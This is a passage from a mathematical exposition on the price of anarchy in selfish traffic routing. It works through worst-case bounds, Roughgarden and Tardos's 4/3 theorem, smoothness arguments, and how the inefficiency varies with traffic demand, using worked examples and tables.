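On those two roads, α is 3 because the averaged cost of x² is x²/3, but the actual ratio is only 1.094. The table works through the chain for this example and for Pigou's network, where α is 2 and the actual ratio is 4/3.

| | x² and 2 + x, demand 4 | Pigou's roads, demand 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C(x), equilibrium | 16 | 1 |
| α Φ(x) | 26 | 1 |
| α Φ(y) | 27.6 | 1.25 |
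| α C(y) | 43.9 | 1.5 |

The increase from 16 to 26 comes entirely from the road with cost 2 + x. On the x² road, the total travel time is 8 and Φ is 8/3, so multiplying Φ by 3 gives exactly 8. On the 2 + x road, the total travel time is also 8, but Φ is 6, so multiplying by 3 gives 18. The same α applies to every road and must be large enough for the steepest cost, so αΦ overestimates the total travel time on roads with flatter costs. Pigou's network has no overestimate because all the equilibrium traffic is on the steep road.

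Replacing Φ(x) with Φ(y) loses only 6 per cent in the first example, because Φ is nearly flat around its minimum and the two patterns are close together. In Pigou's network the patterns are half a unit apart and the loss is 25 per cent.

The increase from 27.6 to 43.9 comes from replacing the averaged costs with the actual costs at the optimum. The x² road has a total travel time of 3.53 there but contributes only 1.18 to Φ, and the 2 + x road has a total travel time of 11.09 but contributes 8.02. There would be no increase if every edge in the optimum had a constant cost up to its load.

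So the bound is accurate only if the equilibrium puts its traffic on edges with steep costs and the optimum puts its traffic on edges with flat ones. Polynomials don't change suddenly from flat to steep, but some other functions do. Roughgarden and Tardos remark that rather contrived costs make the bound tight for every α. A network with two roads comes close for α = 3. The first road always takes time 1. The second takes time 1/3 up to a load of 0.99, then rises linearly to time 1 at a load of 1 and stays there. With one unit of traffic, everybody takes the second road and needs time 1. A planner would divert the last hundredth to the first road, which lowers the social cost to 0.33 + 0.01 = 0.34. The ratio is 2.94, and the bound for these costs is 2.97. Starting the rise closer to a load of 1 brings both numbers nearer to 3.

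With continuous costs and α above 1, the ratio can approach the bound α but never equal it. If the two were equal, Φ(x) would equal Φ(y), so the optimum would itself be an equilibrium and the ratio would be 1.

The gap remains wide for polynomials. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) gives the exact worst cases as 1.63 for degree 2, where the value from the comparison is 3, and 2.15 for degree 4, where it is 5.

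### Bounds that depend on the load

Since the proof needs c_e ≤ α ĉ_e only at the equilibrium loads, a planner who knows that the roads are not too full can use a much smaller α. Write z for the ratio of volume to practical capacity in the BPR formula. The actual cost is then T₀(1 + 0.15 z⁴), the averaged cost is T₀(1 + 0.03 z⁴), and the first divided by the second is

(1 + 0.15 z⁴) / (1 + 0.03 z⁴).

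This bound grows with z and approaches 5 only at unrealistically high loads. At z = 1 it is 1.117, so if no road in a city carries more than its practical capacity at equilibrium, selfish routing makes total travel time at most 12 per cent higher than the optimum, whatever the street plan. The bound is 1.53 at one and a half times the practical capacity and 2.30 at twice the capacity.

Some costs have no finite α at all unless the load is limited. Engineers of data networks often use the cost 1/(u − x), the average delay on a link that handles u packets a second when packets arrive at random at a rate of x a second. The delay grows without limit as x approaches u. Its marginal cost is u/(u − x)², and its averaged cost is

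ĉ(x) = (1/x) ln(u / (u − x)).

The logarithm rises far more slowly than 1/(u − x), so the gap between the actual cost and the averaged cost keeps growing as x approaches u. If ρ = x/u is the fraction of capacity in use, then c/ĉ is ρ/(1 − ρ) divided by ln(1/(1 − ρ)). This ratio is 1.44 at half capacity, about 3.9 at ρ = 0.9, and 21.5 at ρ = 0.99.

These figures again overstate the worst case. Roughgarden shows that when total traffic is at most a fraction ρ of the smallest link capacity, the exact worst case is ½(1 + √(1/(1 − ρ))). This is about 2.1 for ρ = 0.9 and 5.5 for ρ = 0.99. Both the bound and the exact value grow without limit as ρ approaches 1, so the comparison correctly shows that no constant bound covers all queueing networks, but it overstates the loss near capacity by a factor of two to four.

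### Sharper bounds for powers in a range

For costs without constant terms, the bound (d + 1)/(q + 1) is also far from the actual price of anarchy. *Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Wardrop Games* (Dumrauf and Gairing, 2006) proves upper and lower bounds on the price of anarchy for polynomial costs in which the power of every term lies between a lower and an upper limit. According to Benita and colleagues, Dumrauf and Gairing conjectured but could not prove that their upper bounds were the best possible. Benita and colleagues proved it and showed that networks of parallel roads attain the bounds.

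The improvement comes from using the equilibrium inequality directly and leaving Φ out. Let x be an equilibrium and y an optimum. The sum of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e) is then at least 0, so adding w times this sum to the social cost, for any positive number w, can only increase it:

C(x) ≤ sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e) (x_e + w(y_e − x_e)).

Compare each term on the right with the cost of the same edge in the optimum. For an edge with cost a x^d, and with t for the ratio x_e/y_e, the term is t^d (w − (w − 1)t) times a y_e^(d+1). For w above 1 this factor is largest at t = dw/((d + 1)(w − 1)), where it equals

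g_d(w) = d^d w^(d+1) / ((d + 1)^(d+1) (w − 1)^d).

The price of anarchy is therefore at most the largest g_d(w) among the powers d that occur in the network, and w can be chosen to minimize this bound. If only one power d occurs, w = d + 1 makes the bound 1, which proves the same-power theorem again.

With two powers, no single w minimizes g for both. For powers 1 and 2, w = 2 gives g₁ = 1 but g₂ = 1.185, while w = 3 gives g₂ = 1 but g₁ = 1.125. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at w = 27/11, where both are 1.0355. For powers in between, g never exceeds the larger of its values at the lowest and highest powers, so those two powers determine the bound. Benita and colleagues derive the bound by linear programming, where w is the dual variable of the equilibrium condition.

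Two roads are enough to reach a price of anarchy of 1.0355. Let their costs be x and 0.12x², where x is the load on each road, and let the total demand be 8. At equilibrium the loads are 3 and 5, both roads take time 3, and the social cost is 24. The marginal costs, 2x and 0.36x², are equal at loads of 32/9 and 40/9, where the social cost is 23.18. The social cost at equilibrium is 1.0355 times this optimum. The optimum moves only about half a unit of traffic from the steeper second road to the first.

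| Lowest power | Highest power | Comparison bound (d + 1)/(q + 1) | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.0355 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.0982 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.1676 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.0147 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.0450 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.0080 |

Even if the powers range from 1 to 4, selfish routing adds at most 17 per cent to the optimal total travel time when empty roads take no time. By the argument about constants, the same limit holds when empty roads do take time, provided that all the routes open to a traveller take equally long when empty. Adding a fixed time to each traveller's trip only brings the ratio closer to 1. If those empty times can differ, the worst-case ratio is 2.15, which a network can reach even if 4 is its only power apart from the constants.

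## Exact worst-case bounds

Comparing the averaged costs with the actual ones shows that the price of anarchy is at most 2 when all edge costs are linear, but it is only 4/3 in Pigou's and Braess's networks. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the exact bound by relating the equilibrium directly to an optimum for a smaller amount of traffic.

### Scaling the demand

Suppose every edge has a cost a_e x^d + b_e with the same power d, while the coefficients may differ. The marginal cost is then (d + 1) a_e x^d + b_e. Write k for (d + 1)^(1/d), so that k^d = d + 1. Then

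m_e(x) = a_e (kx)^d + b_e = c_e(kx).

The marginal cost of an edge at any load is its travel time at k times that load. Dividing every load in an equilibrium by k therefore makes each edge's marginal cost equal to its original travel time, so the routes that were fastest now have the lowest marginal cost. This means the reduced loads are a social optimum for the original demand divided by k.

The factor k is 2 for linear costs and about 1.73 for d = 2, 1.59 for d = 3 and 1.495 for d = 4. If every road in a city follows the BPR formula with the fourth power, scaling today's equilibrium flows to 67 per cent gives the optimal flows for 67 per cent of today's traffic.

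In Pigou's network, one unit of traffic all takes the narrow road at equilibrium. When the demand is 1/2, the optimum also sends all the traffic down that road. In Braess's network with the free link, one unit of traffic all crosses the link at equilibrium. When the demand is 1/2, the optimum also sends all the traffic across the link, and the total travel time is 0.5, compared with 0.625 without the link. The link therefore reduces travel time at a demand of 1/2, although it slows everyone down at a demand of 1.

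### The 4/3 theorem

Roughgarden and Tardos use this fact to bound the optimal cost from below. They build the optimal flow in two stages, starting with the scaled-down equilibrium and then adding the rest of the traffic.

Let x be an equilibrium, let z be the pattern with loads z_e = x_e/k, and let y be any pattern that meets the full demand. The total time on an edge, as a function of its load, is convex, so its graph never falls below its tangent at z_e:

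y_e c_e(y_e) ≥ z_e c_e(z_e) + (y_e − z_e) m_e(z_e).

The marginal cost m_e(z_e) equals c_e(x_e), the travel time at equilibrium. Adding up the edges gives

C(y) ≥ C(z) + sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e)(y_e − z_e).

By the equilibrium inequality, the sum of c_e(x_e) y_e is at least C(x). The sum of c_e(x_e) z_e is exactly C(x)/k. Therefore

C(y) ≥ C(z) + (1 − 1/k) C(x).

The second term is the increase in total travel time from adding the remaining traffic. Each unit of this traffic adds at least as much time as a traveller on the same trip spends at equilibrium, because the marginal costs are already that high before it is added.

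The scaled-down equilibrium is not cheap either. Its loads are smaller than the equilibrium loads by the factor k, and its travel times are smaller by at most the factor d + 1, since the constants b_e do not shrink. So C(z) is at least C(x)/(k(d + 1)), and the two parts add up to

C(y) ≥ [1 − d (d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)] C(x).

For d = 1, the scaled-down equilibrium costs at least a quarter of C(x) and the added traffic costs at least half. Every traffic pattern therefore costs at least 3/4 of C(x), so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos prove the linear case in full and note that the same analysis covers any common power. For d = 4, the bound is 2.151.

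The second part of the argument, which bounds the travel time added by the other half of the traffic, is often exact. Suppose Pigou's wide road takes time 1 and his narrow road takes x + 1/2, where x is the traffic on it. At equilibrium, half a unit uses each road and everyone's trip takes time 1. Halving the traffic on each road gives a total travel time of 7/16. The other half unit adds 1/2, and the sum, 15/16, is exactly the total travel time at the optimum. The general bound is higher than the true ratio of 16/15 only because it uses 1/4 instead of 7/16 for the halved traffic, as if the narrow road took no time when empty.

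The theorem also limits the Braess effect. With linear costs and a single origin and destination, all travellers need the same time at equilibrium, so closing roads can never cut that time by more than a quarter. Roughgarden and Tardos transfer this result to a mechanical device that Cohen and Horowitz described in 1991. A weight hangs from a spring, a taut string and a second spring, connected end to end. One slack string connects the support to the top of the lower spring, and another connects the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. When someone cuts the taut string, the weight rises, because the springs now share the load side by side. Force corresponds to traffic, length to travel time, springs to congestible roads and strings to roads of constant cost. Cutting strings or springs can never reduce the weight's distance from the support by more than a quarter.

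### A separate factor for each road

If the powers differ between edges, no single factor k works. For example, when 4 units of traffic split between parallel roads with travel times x² and 2 + x, each road carries 2 units at equilibrium and has a travel time of 4. Lowering each road's marginal cost to 4 requires dividing the first load by √3, to about 1.15, and the second by 2, to 1. On parallel roads these loads still form a traffic pattern, with a demand of 2.15. But if the roads were in series on one route, 1.15 units would arrive at the junction between them and only 1 unit would leave.

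Roughgarden showed that this does not matter. The tangent inequality concerns one edge at a time, so the reduced loads need not fit together. For each edge, choose a load z_e at which the marginal cost equals the equilibrium travel time c_e(x_e). Such a load exists if x c_e(x) is convex, because the marginal cost then rises continuously from c_e(0), which is at most c_e(x_e), to m_e(x_e), which is at least c_e(x_e). Writing y_e − z_e as (x_e − z_e) + (y_e − x_e), the tangent inequalities add up to

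C(y) ≥ sum of [z_e c_e(z_e) + (x_e − z_e) c_e(x_e)] + sum of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e).

By the equilibrium inequality, the last sum is at least 0. It remains to compare the bracket with x_e c_e(x_e), the total time on the same edge at equilibrium. Roughgarden calls the largest possible ratio the anarchy value of the cost c:

A(c) = the largest value, over all loads x, of x c(x) / (z c(z) + (x − z) c(x)), where m(z) = c(x).

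If no edge cost function in a network has an anarchy value above A, every feasible flow has a total cost of at least C(x)/A, where x is the Wardrop equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is at most A.

The formula describes a network in which x units of traffic travel on two parallel roads, one with cost c and the other with the constant cost c(x). At equilibrium, all the traffic takes the first road, and the total time, x c(x), is the numerator. A planner leaves z units on that road and sends the rest to the constant-cost road, and the resulting total time is the denominator. The anarchy value is therefore the worst ratio that the cost c can produce in a network like Pigou's.

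In the example, the cost x² has an anarchy value of 1.626, which is its ratio at every load. The ratio for 2 + x at a load of 2 is 8/7, or 1.143. Each road has a total time of 8 at equilibrium, so every traffic pattern has a total time of at least 8/1.626 + 8/1.143 = 11.92. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 16/11.92 = 1.342. Its true value is 1.094, and the comparison with averaged costs gave an upper bound of 3.

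### The proof from the equilibrium inequality

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, found a much shorter proof, which uses neither marginal costs nor scaled-down loads. Let x be an equilibrium and y any other pattern for the same demand. The equilibrium inequality says that C(x) is at most the sum of c_e(x_e) y_e. Replacing c_e(x_e) with c_e(y_e) and adding the difference gives

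C(x) ≤ C(y) + sum over all edges e of (c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)) y_e.

The last sum is the error from pricing the pattern y at the equilibrium travel times. For a linear cost ax + b, one term of it is a(x − y)y, which is largest at y = x/2 and is therefore at most ax²/4. This in turn is at most a quarter of x c(x). The whole sum is then at most C(x)/4, so

C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4,

and C(x) is at most 4/3 of C(y).

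Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later showed this geometrically in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. On a plot of an edge's travel time against its load, (c(x) − c(y))y is the area of a rectangle of width y that fits between the cost line and a horizontal line at height c(x). The space between these two lines is a triangle, and the rectangle fills at most half of it. The triangle fills at most half of the larger rectangle with sides x and c(x), so (c(x) − c(y))y is at most a quarter of x·c(x).

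For other costs, the quarter becomes a number β, the largest share of the large rectangle that the small one can take:

β = the largest value of (c(x) − c(y)) y / (x c(x)), over all costs c in the class and all loads x and y.

The same two lines of algebra show that the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). For a polynomial of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, shrinking the load to a fraction t of its value leaves at least the fraction t^d of the travel time. The share is then at most t(1 − t^d), which is largest at t = 1/k, the scaling factor from before. This gives

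β = d / (d + 1)^((d+1)/d),

and 1/(1 − β) is the bound of the two-part proof. The polynomials may now mix powers freely, as long as none exceeds d.

If x c(x) is convex and smooth, the small rectangle is largest at the load z where m(z) = c(x), and 1/(1 − β) equals the anarchy value. But β is also defined without these conditions, so the proof of Correa and colleagues covers more costs, such as a road whose travel time equals its load up to 1 and then stays at 1, where x c(x) is not convex. If the cost is concave and the load falls to the fraction t, the travel time is still at least the fraction t of what it was. So β is at most 1/4, and the 4/3 bound holds for all concave costs, not only linear ones.

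The bound from β is also exact for costs that are flat and then steep. For a road that takes 1/3 up to a load of 0.99 and then climbs to 1, the largest small rectangle has width 0.99 and height 2/3, so β is 0.66. The bound is 1/0.34, or about 2.94, which is exactly the ratio when this road runs in parallel with a constant-cost road.

### Two roads that attain the bound

If a class of costs includes the constants, its worst-case price of anarchy is at least 1/(1 − β). Take a cost c and a load x that attain β, and let x units of traffic choose between a road with cost c and a road with constant cost c(x). At equilibrium all the traffic takes the first road, and the social cost is x c(x). If a planner leaves only y units there, each of them saves c(x) − c(y), and those who move lose nothing. The largest total saving is β x c(x), so the optimum costs (1 − β) x c(x).

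For polynomials of degree d, this is Pigou's network with x^d in place of x. One unit of traffic chooses between roads with costs x^d and 1. Everybody takes the first road and needs time 1. A planner leaves 1/k units there, and the social cost falls to

1 − d (d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d).

With d = 4, the planner sends a third of the travellers to the long road, where their trip takes as long as before. The trip for the other two thirds now takes only 0.2, and the social cost falls from 1 to 0.465.

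As d grows, the planner needs to move a smaller share of the travellers, because the steep road's cost is close to zero at any load noticeably below 1. With d = 10, moving 21 per cent of the travellers to the long road cuts the social cost to 0.285. For large d, 1/k is about 1 − (ln d)/d, so about (ln d)/d of the travellers take the long road at the optimum, and the optimal social cost shrinks at the same rate. The price of anarchy grows like d/ln d, so it has no upper limit if the costs can be arbitrarily steep, but it grows more slowly than the bound d + 1 from the averaged costs.

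The queueing cost 1/(u − x) needs a limit on the load. Let ρ be the largest fraction of its capacity that any link carries at equilibrium, and let q = √(1 − ρ). On a link with load ρu, the marginal cost falls to the equilibrium travel time at a load of (1 − q)u, where the travel time is q times its equilibrium value. Putting these numbers into the definition gives β = (1 − q)/(1 + q), so the price of anarchy is at most

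½ (1 + 1/√(1 − ρ)).

The bound on the price of anarchy is 1.21 when each link carries at most half its capacity, and 1.5 when each carries at most three quarters. Roughgarden's bound for lightly loaded networks has the same value, but this argument limits only the load on each link, not the total traffic.

| Edge costs | β | Exact worst case | Bound from averaged costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.250 | 1.333 | 2 |
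| Degree 2 | 0.385 | 1.626 | 3 |
| Degree 3 | 0.472 | 1.896 | 4 |
| Degree 4 | 0.535 | 2.151 | 5 |
| Degree 10 | 0.715 | 3.51 | 11 |
| Degree d | d/(d + 1)^((d+1)/d) | 1/(1 − β), which grows like d/ln d | d + 1 |
| 1/(u − x), loads up to ρu | (1 − q)/(1 + q), with q = √(1 − ρ) | ½(1 + 1/q) | ρ/((1 − ρ) ln(1/(1 − ρ))) |

### Why the shape of the network does not matter

The upper bound holds for every network, and two parallel roads already reach it. Roughgarden concluded that the price of anarchy of a class of costs does not depend on which network shapes one allows. Forbidding crossings, or allowing only one origin and one destination, would therefore not improve the worst case. Neither interference between travellers with different destinations nor the Braess effect in large networks can raise the price of anarchy above the two-road ratio.

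The worst-case bound does not depend on the network's shape, because the proof uses that shape only through the equilibrium inequality, which holds in every network. The rest of the proof compares costs on a single edge. The worst edge is one that a planner would use in moderation but selfish travellers overcrowd, and two parallel roads are enough to produce this overcrowding.

The two-road example needs a road with constant cost, and some classes of cost functions contain no constants. Suppose that every road must have the cost 1 + x. Traffic on parallel roads then splits evenly, which is optimal, but connecting roads in series can make the equilibrium inefficient. A chain of ten such roads costs 10(1 + x), and a hundred of these chains in parallel can carry a lot of traffic with little added delay, so together they act almost like one road with a constant cost of 10. Suppose 9 units of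 traffic can use either these chains or a single road of cost 1 + x. At equilibrium all the traffic takes the single road, which then costs 10, and the total is 90. If a planner instead spreads 4.5 units over the chains, each chain carries 0.045 units and costs 10.45, the single road costs 5.5, and the total is 71.8. The ratio is therefore at least 1.25, and it approaches 4/3 with more traffic and with longer and more numerous chains.

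Roughgarden proved that this construction works whenever at least one cost in the class is positive on an empty road. If all empty roads take no time, the bound may be too high. For example, costs of the form ax have an anarchy value of 4/3, but every equilibrium of a network with only these costs is optimal.

With a single origin and destination, no traffic pattern can shorten the longest trip at equilibrium by a factor greater than 1/(1 − β), as Correa and colleagues note. This follows from the same bound on average travel time, because all travellers take equally long at equilibrium, and in any other pattern the longest trip is at least as long as the average.

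### Roads that take time when empty

The worst case for degree 4 requires a road that takes no time to travel when empty. On real roads, the empty travel time is a large part of the trip even at rush hour, and Correa and colleagues use this to tighten the bound.

Write the cost of an edge as its empty travel time c(0) plus a congestion term. The difference c(x) − c(y) contains only the congestion term, so the small rectangle is at most β times the load multiplied by the congestion term. The sum in the short proof is then at most β times the total delay from congestion, not β times the total travel time. If the empty travel times make up a fraction η of the total, the price of anarchy is at most

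1 / (1 − (1 − η) β).

For costs of degree 4, if congestion at most doubles travel times, η is at least 1/2 and the bound falls from 2.151 to 1.365. Correa and colleagues state the condition for every road separately. If the same β applies to every congestion term, as with the BPR formula, the condition needs to hold only for the network as a whole, because the proof adds up the delays on all edges. They cite a 2005 Texas Transportation Institute report that found Los Angeles was the most congested city in the United States, where rush-hour trips took 1.75 times as long as trips on empty roads. With that figure the bound is about 1.30.

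If no road carries more than its practical capacity at equilibrium, the congestion term in the BPR formula is at most 13 per cent of the travel time, and the bound is 1.075. For the same roads, the bound from the averaged costs was 1.117. If the limit is twice the practical capacity, the bound is 1.61, compared with 2.30 from the averaged costs.

### An optimum with twice the traffic

These bounds require some knowledge of the costs, because steep cost functions can make the price of anarchy arbitrarily large. But Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any nonnegative, continuous and nondecreasing costs, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most the optimal total travel time in the same network with twice the traffic between every origin and destination.

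The proof again prices one pattern at the travel times of another. Let x be the equilibrium, and let y be any pattern that carries twice the demand. The pattern y/2 then meets the original demand, so by the equilibrium inequality the sum of c_e(x_e) y_e/2 is at least C(x). Doubling gives

2 C(x) ≤ sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e) y_e = C(y) + sum over all edges e of (c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)) y_e.

A term of the last sum is positive only if y_e < x_e, and then it is at most c_e(x_e) x_e, so the sum is at most C(x). Subtracting C(x) from both sides gives C(x) ≤ C(y).

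The original proof, which is a little longer, raises each edge's cost to its equilibrium value at all loads below the equilibrium load. Every path then takes at least the equilibrium travel time, even in an empty network, so routing twice the traffic costs at least 2C(x). The change adds at most C(x) to the cost of any traffic pattern, so routing twice the traffic costs at least C(x) under the true costs.

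Pigou's network with edge costs x^d and 1 shows that the factor of 2 cannot be smaller. One unit of traffic has a social cost of 1 at equilibrium. With 2 units and large d, the optimal routing sends almost one unit along the first edge at very little cost and the rest along the second, for a total close to 1. With 1.5 units the total would be close to 0.5, which is below the equilibrium cost. In general, with 1 + δ times the original demand, the optimal cost is at least δ times the original equilibrium cost C(x).

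If the costs are known to be less steep, a smaller increase in traffic is enough. The last sum is then at most β C(x), so the equilibrium costs no more than an optimum with 1 + β times the traffic. For linear costs this factor is 5/4, which Correa and colleagues credit to Chakrabarty. It is exact for Pigou's original roads. With 1.25 units of traffic, the optimum puts 0.5 on the narrow road and 0.75 on the long one, for a total cost of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is also the equilibrium cost with 1 unit. For polynomials of degree 4 the factor is 1.535.

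*Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2020) restates the doubled-traffic theorem as a result about faster roads, which answers the objection that nobody has to choose between selfish traffic and twice as much well-managed traffic. If each edge cost c(x) is replaced by c(x/2)/2, so that a road with twice the load takes half as long, the equilibrium on the faster roads costs at most as much as the optimum on the old roads with the same demand. Halving the loads of the new equilibrium gives an equilibrium of the old network at half the demand. Its social cost is the same, because each edge carries half the load at twice the travel time. By the doubled-traffic theorem, this cost is at most that of the optimum at full demand.

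For the queueing cost 1/(u − x), the faster link has cost 1/(2u − x), which is the cost of a link with twice the capacity. In a data network with these costs, selfish routing with every link's capacity doubled is therefore at least as good as optimal routing on the original links. The theorem is less useful for roads. In the BPR formula, the faster road has twice the capacity and half the empty travel time, so adding lanes does not meet the condition unless cars also drive twice as fast on the empty road.

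### The smoothness scheme

The short proof and the doubled-traffic proof follow one pattern, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, defined for games in general. Take two outcomes of a game, and let each player in turn switch from their choice in the first outcome to their choice in the second, while all others stay put. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the costs that the players would have after these switches always add up to at most

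λ times the social cost of the second outcome + μ times the social cost of the first.

In an equilibrium no such switch helps, so its social cost is at most this sum. If the second outcome is optimal and μ is below 1, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

A single traveller in Wardrop's model does not change any load by switching. Moving from the pattern x to a route in the pattern y therefore costs the travel time of that route at the loads of x, and over all travellers these times add up to the sum of c_e(x_e) y_e. Smoothness then means that

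sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e) y_e ≤ λ C(y) + μ C(x) for all patterns x and y.

The short proof establishes this with λ = 1 and μ = β. Linear costs are (1, 1/4)-smooth, which gives a bound of 4/3. The doubled-traffic proof uses λ = μ = 1. These values give no bound on the price of anarchy, since 1 − μ is 0, but they are useful when the second pattern carries more traffic than the first.

Other values of λ give the sharper bounds for costs without constant terms. The proofs of those bounds add w times the equilibrium inequality to the social cost, which amounts to choosing μ = 1 − 1/w. For powers 1 and 2, the best weight is w = 27/11, so λ ≈ 0.42, μ ≈ 0.59 and the bound λ/(1 − μ) is 1.0355. If constant terms are allowed, so that the powers range from 0 to d, the best weight is w = 1/(1 − β). Then λ = 1 and μ = β again, so the short proof already gives the best bound this method can. *Approximation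 in Algorithmic Game Theory* lists Wardrop's model among many settings where researchers obtain bounds this way.

The proof by averaged costs does not fit the smoothness scheme. It relies on the fact that an equilibrium minimises Φ, so it gives no bound for traffic that is not at equilibrium. A smoothness inequality holds for any two traffic patterns, and the proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, to compare each traveller's current route with their route in the optimum. If that comparison holds only approximately, the bound weakens gradually.

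Suppose that travellers do not notice small differences, so that everyone's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one. The social cost is then at most (1 + ε)(C(y) + β C(x)), and its ratio to the optimum is at most

(1 + ε) / (1 − (1 + ε) β).

With linear costs and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the bound rises from 1.33 to 1.52. The same step in the doubled-traffic proof shows that a pattern with tolerance ε costs at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the optimum with twice the traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos had already stated this bound in 2001.

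The equilibrium bound also holds on average for traffic that changes daily, even if it is not near an equilibrium on any day, as long as no traveller could have saved time on average over many days by taking the same route every day. Game theorists call this having no regret, and simple learning rules that use only past travel times can achieve it. Each traveller's average time is then at most what their route in the optimum would have taken on the same days. Adding up the smoothness inequality over all days shows that the average social cost is at most 1/(1 − β) times the optimum. Roughgarden proves the corresponding result for every smooth game with finitely many players.

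The no-regret condition excludes drivers who overreact. If 4 units of traffic choose between roads with travel times x² and 2 + x, and everyone takes the road that was faster the day before, their travel time alternates between 16 and 6 and averages 11. A driver who always took the second road would average 4, so these drivers have high regret. Their average social cost is 44, about three times the optimum of 14.62, while the bound for costs of degree 2 is 1.626 times the optimum.

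## How the inefficiency changes with the amount of traffic

Worst-case bounds on the price of anarchy hold at every level of demand, so they cannot show at which levels a particular network is inefficient. We can find these levels by keeping the roads fixed and increasing the demand. On most road networks, the price of anarchy is exactly 1 at low demand, rises and falls with sharp corners in its graph as demand grows, and returns towards 1 in heavy traffic.

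Pigou's network is the simplest example. It has a long road with constant cost 1 and a narrow road with cost x when x units of traffic use it. Let r be the demand. Up to r = 1/2, everybody takes the narrow road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time is 1. Above r = 1/2, the optimum has half a unit on the narrow road and the rest on the long one, but selfish travellers all stay on the narrow road until r = 1. The ratio is then r²/(r − 1/4), which reaches 4/3 at r = 1. Above r = 1, all additional traffic takes the long road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, and the ratio is r/(r − 1/4), which is 1.14 at a demand of 2 and 1.03 at a demand of 10. The ratio falls because selfish routing adds the same 1/4 to the total travel time at every demand above 1, while the total keeps growing.

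The curve has a corner at r = 1, where its slope drops from 0.89 to −0.44. It has no corner at r = 1/2, where only the planner's routing changes.

### Light traffic

Suppose each origin-destination pair has one route that is strictly faster than all others when the roads are empty. If demand is low enough, this route stays the fastest even if it carries all the traffic in the network, so every traveller takes it. Marginal costs equal travel times when the roads are empty and stay close to them at low demand, so a planner who compares marginal costs picks the same routes. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues use this argument to prove the price of anarchy is exactly 1 up to some positive demand.

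Two routes may also tie for the lowest cost when empty. If every road has a BPR cost with the same power, the ratio is still exactly 1 in light traffic, because only the tied routes carry traffic, their constant terms are equal, and the same-power theorem applies to the remaining terms.

When the cost functions have no constant terms, the flat stretch can disappear. On two roads with costs x and x², both roads carry traffic at every demand r > 0, and the ratio is always above 1. The ratio is about 1 + r/4 when r is small and peaks at 1.0355 when r is 0.96, which is the worst case for powers 1 and 2. In heavy traffic it is about 1 + 0.089/√r.

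### Rises, falls and corners

O'Hare, Connors and Watling (2016), in *Mechanisms that Govern how the Price of Anarchy varies with Travel Demand*, studied why the price of anarchy rises and falls as demand grows. One of their examples has up to ten parallel roads with costs 1 + x, 2 + x, 3 + x and so on. With three roads, selfish travellers start using the second road at a demand of 1 and the third at a demand of 3. A planner starts using them at half those demands, 0.5 and 1.5, because of the scaling rule for linear costs.

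| Demand | Roads carrying traffic at equilibrium | Roads carrying traffic at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.067 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.038 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 3 | 1.033 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.059 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.021 |

When a planner starts using another road, the optimal cost grows more slowly and the ratio bends upwards. The equilibrium cost also grows more slowly once selfish travellers start using that road, and the ratio turns down with a corner. Once they use all three roads, the ratio is 1 + 1.5/(r² + 6r − 1.5), which falls steadily as r grows.

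More traffic can also make travellers abandon a route, which has the opposite effects. In Braess's simplified network with the free link, everyone uses the link until demand reaches 1, where the ratio is 4/3. As demand r grows further, travellers return to the two old routes, and the ratio falls as 4/(2 + r). At a demand of 2, the last traveller leaves the link, the equilibrium becomes optimal, and the ratio stays at 1 from there on. The slope of the ratio jumps from −1/4 to 0 at this point.

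O'Hare and colleagues therefore count four events that shape the curve, since a route can enter or leave use at either the equilibrium or the optimum. A change in one group's demand can also cause such an event for another group. In their five-road example, one unit of traffic to a second destination can take a direct road or share a road with traffic to the first. As demand for the first destination grows, the shared road fills up, and the second group moves to its direct road even though its own demand is unchanged.

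O'Hare and colleagues proved that the optimal cost, as a function of traffic demand, has no corners. Their results on which way the price of anarchy turns rely partly on conjectures and simulations.

### The minimum of Φ as a function of demand

The Beckmann objective explains why only the travellers' own route changes produce corners. For a single origin and destination, let V(r) be the minimum of Φ at demand r. The slope V'(r) is the equilibrium travel time λ(r).

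To see why, let x be an equilibrium for demand r and y any pattern for a slightly larger demand r + ε. As in the proof of Beckmann's theorem, Φ(y) − Φ(x) is at least the total cost of y minus the total cost of x, both at the travel times of x. At those times no trip takes less than λ(r), so the difference is at least

(r + ε) λ(r) − r λ(r) = ε λ(r).

Putting the extra traffic on a fastest route raises Φ at exactly this rate, which is the lowest possible.

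All r travellers need the time λ(r), so the social cost of the equilibrium is r V'(r). Let W(r) be the social cost of the optimum. The price of anarchy at demand r is then

r V'(r) / W(r).

If x c(x) is convex on every edge, W(r) is the minimum of the Beckmann objective for the marginal costs, so its slope is also continuous. λ(r) is continuous too, but its slope may jump, and the ratio can have corners only at those jumps.

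*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) uses these facts to describe how the price of anarchy varies between light and heavy traffic. It calls a demand a breakpoint if the set of edges on fastest routes changes there. If every edge cost has a positive slope, the price of anarchy is smooth around any demand at which every edge on a fastest route carries traffic.

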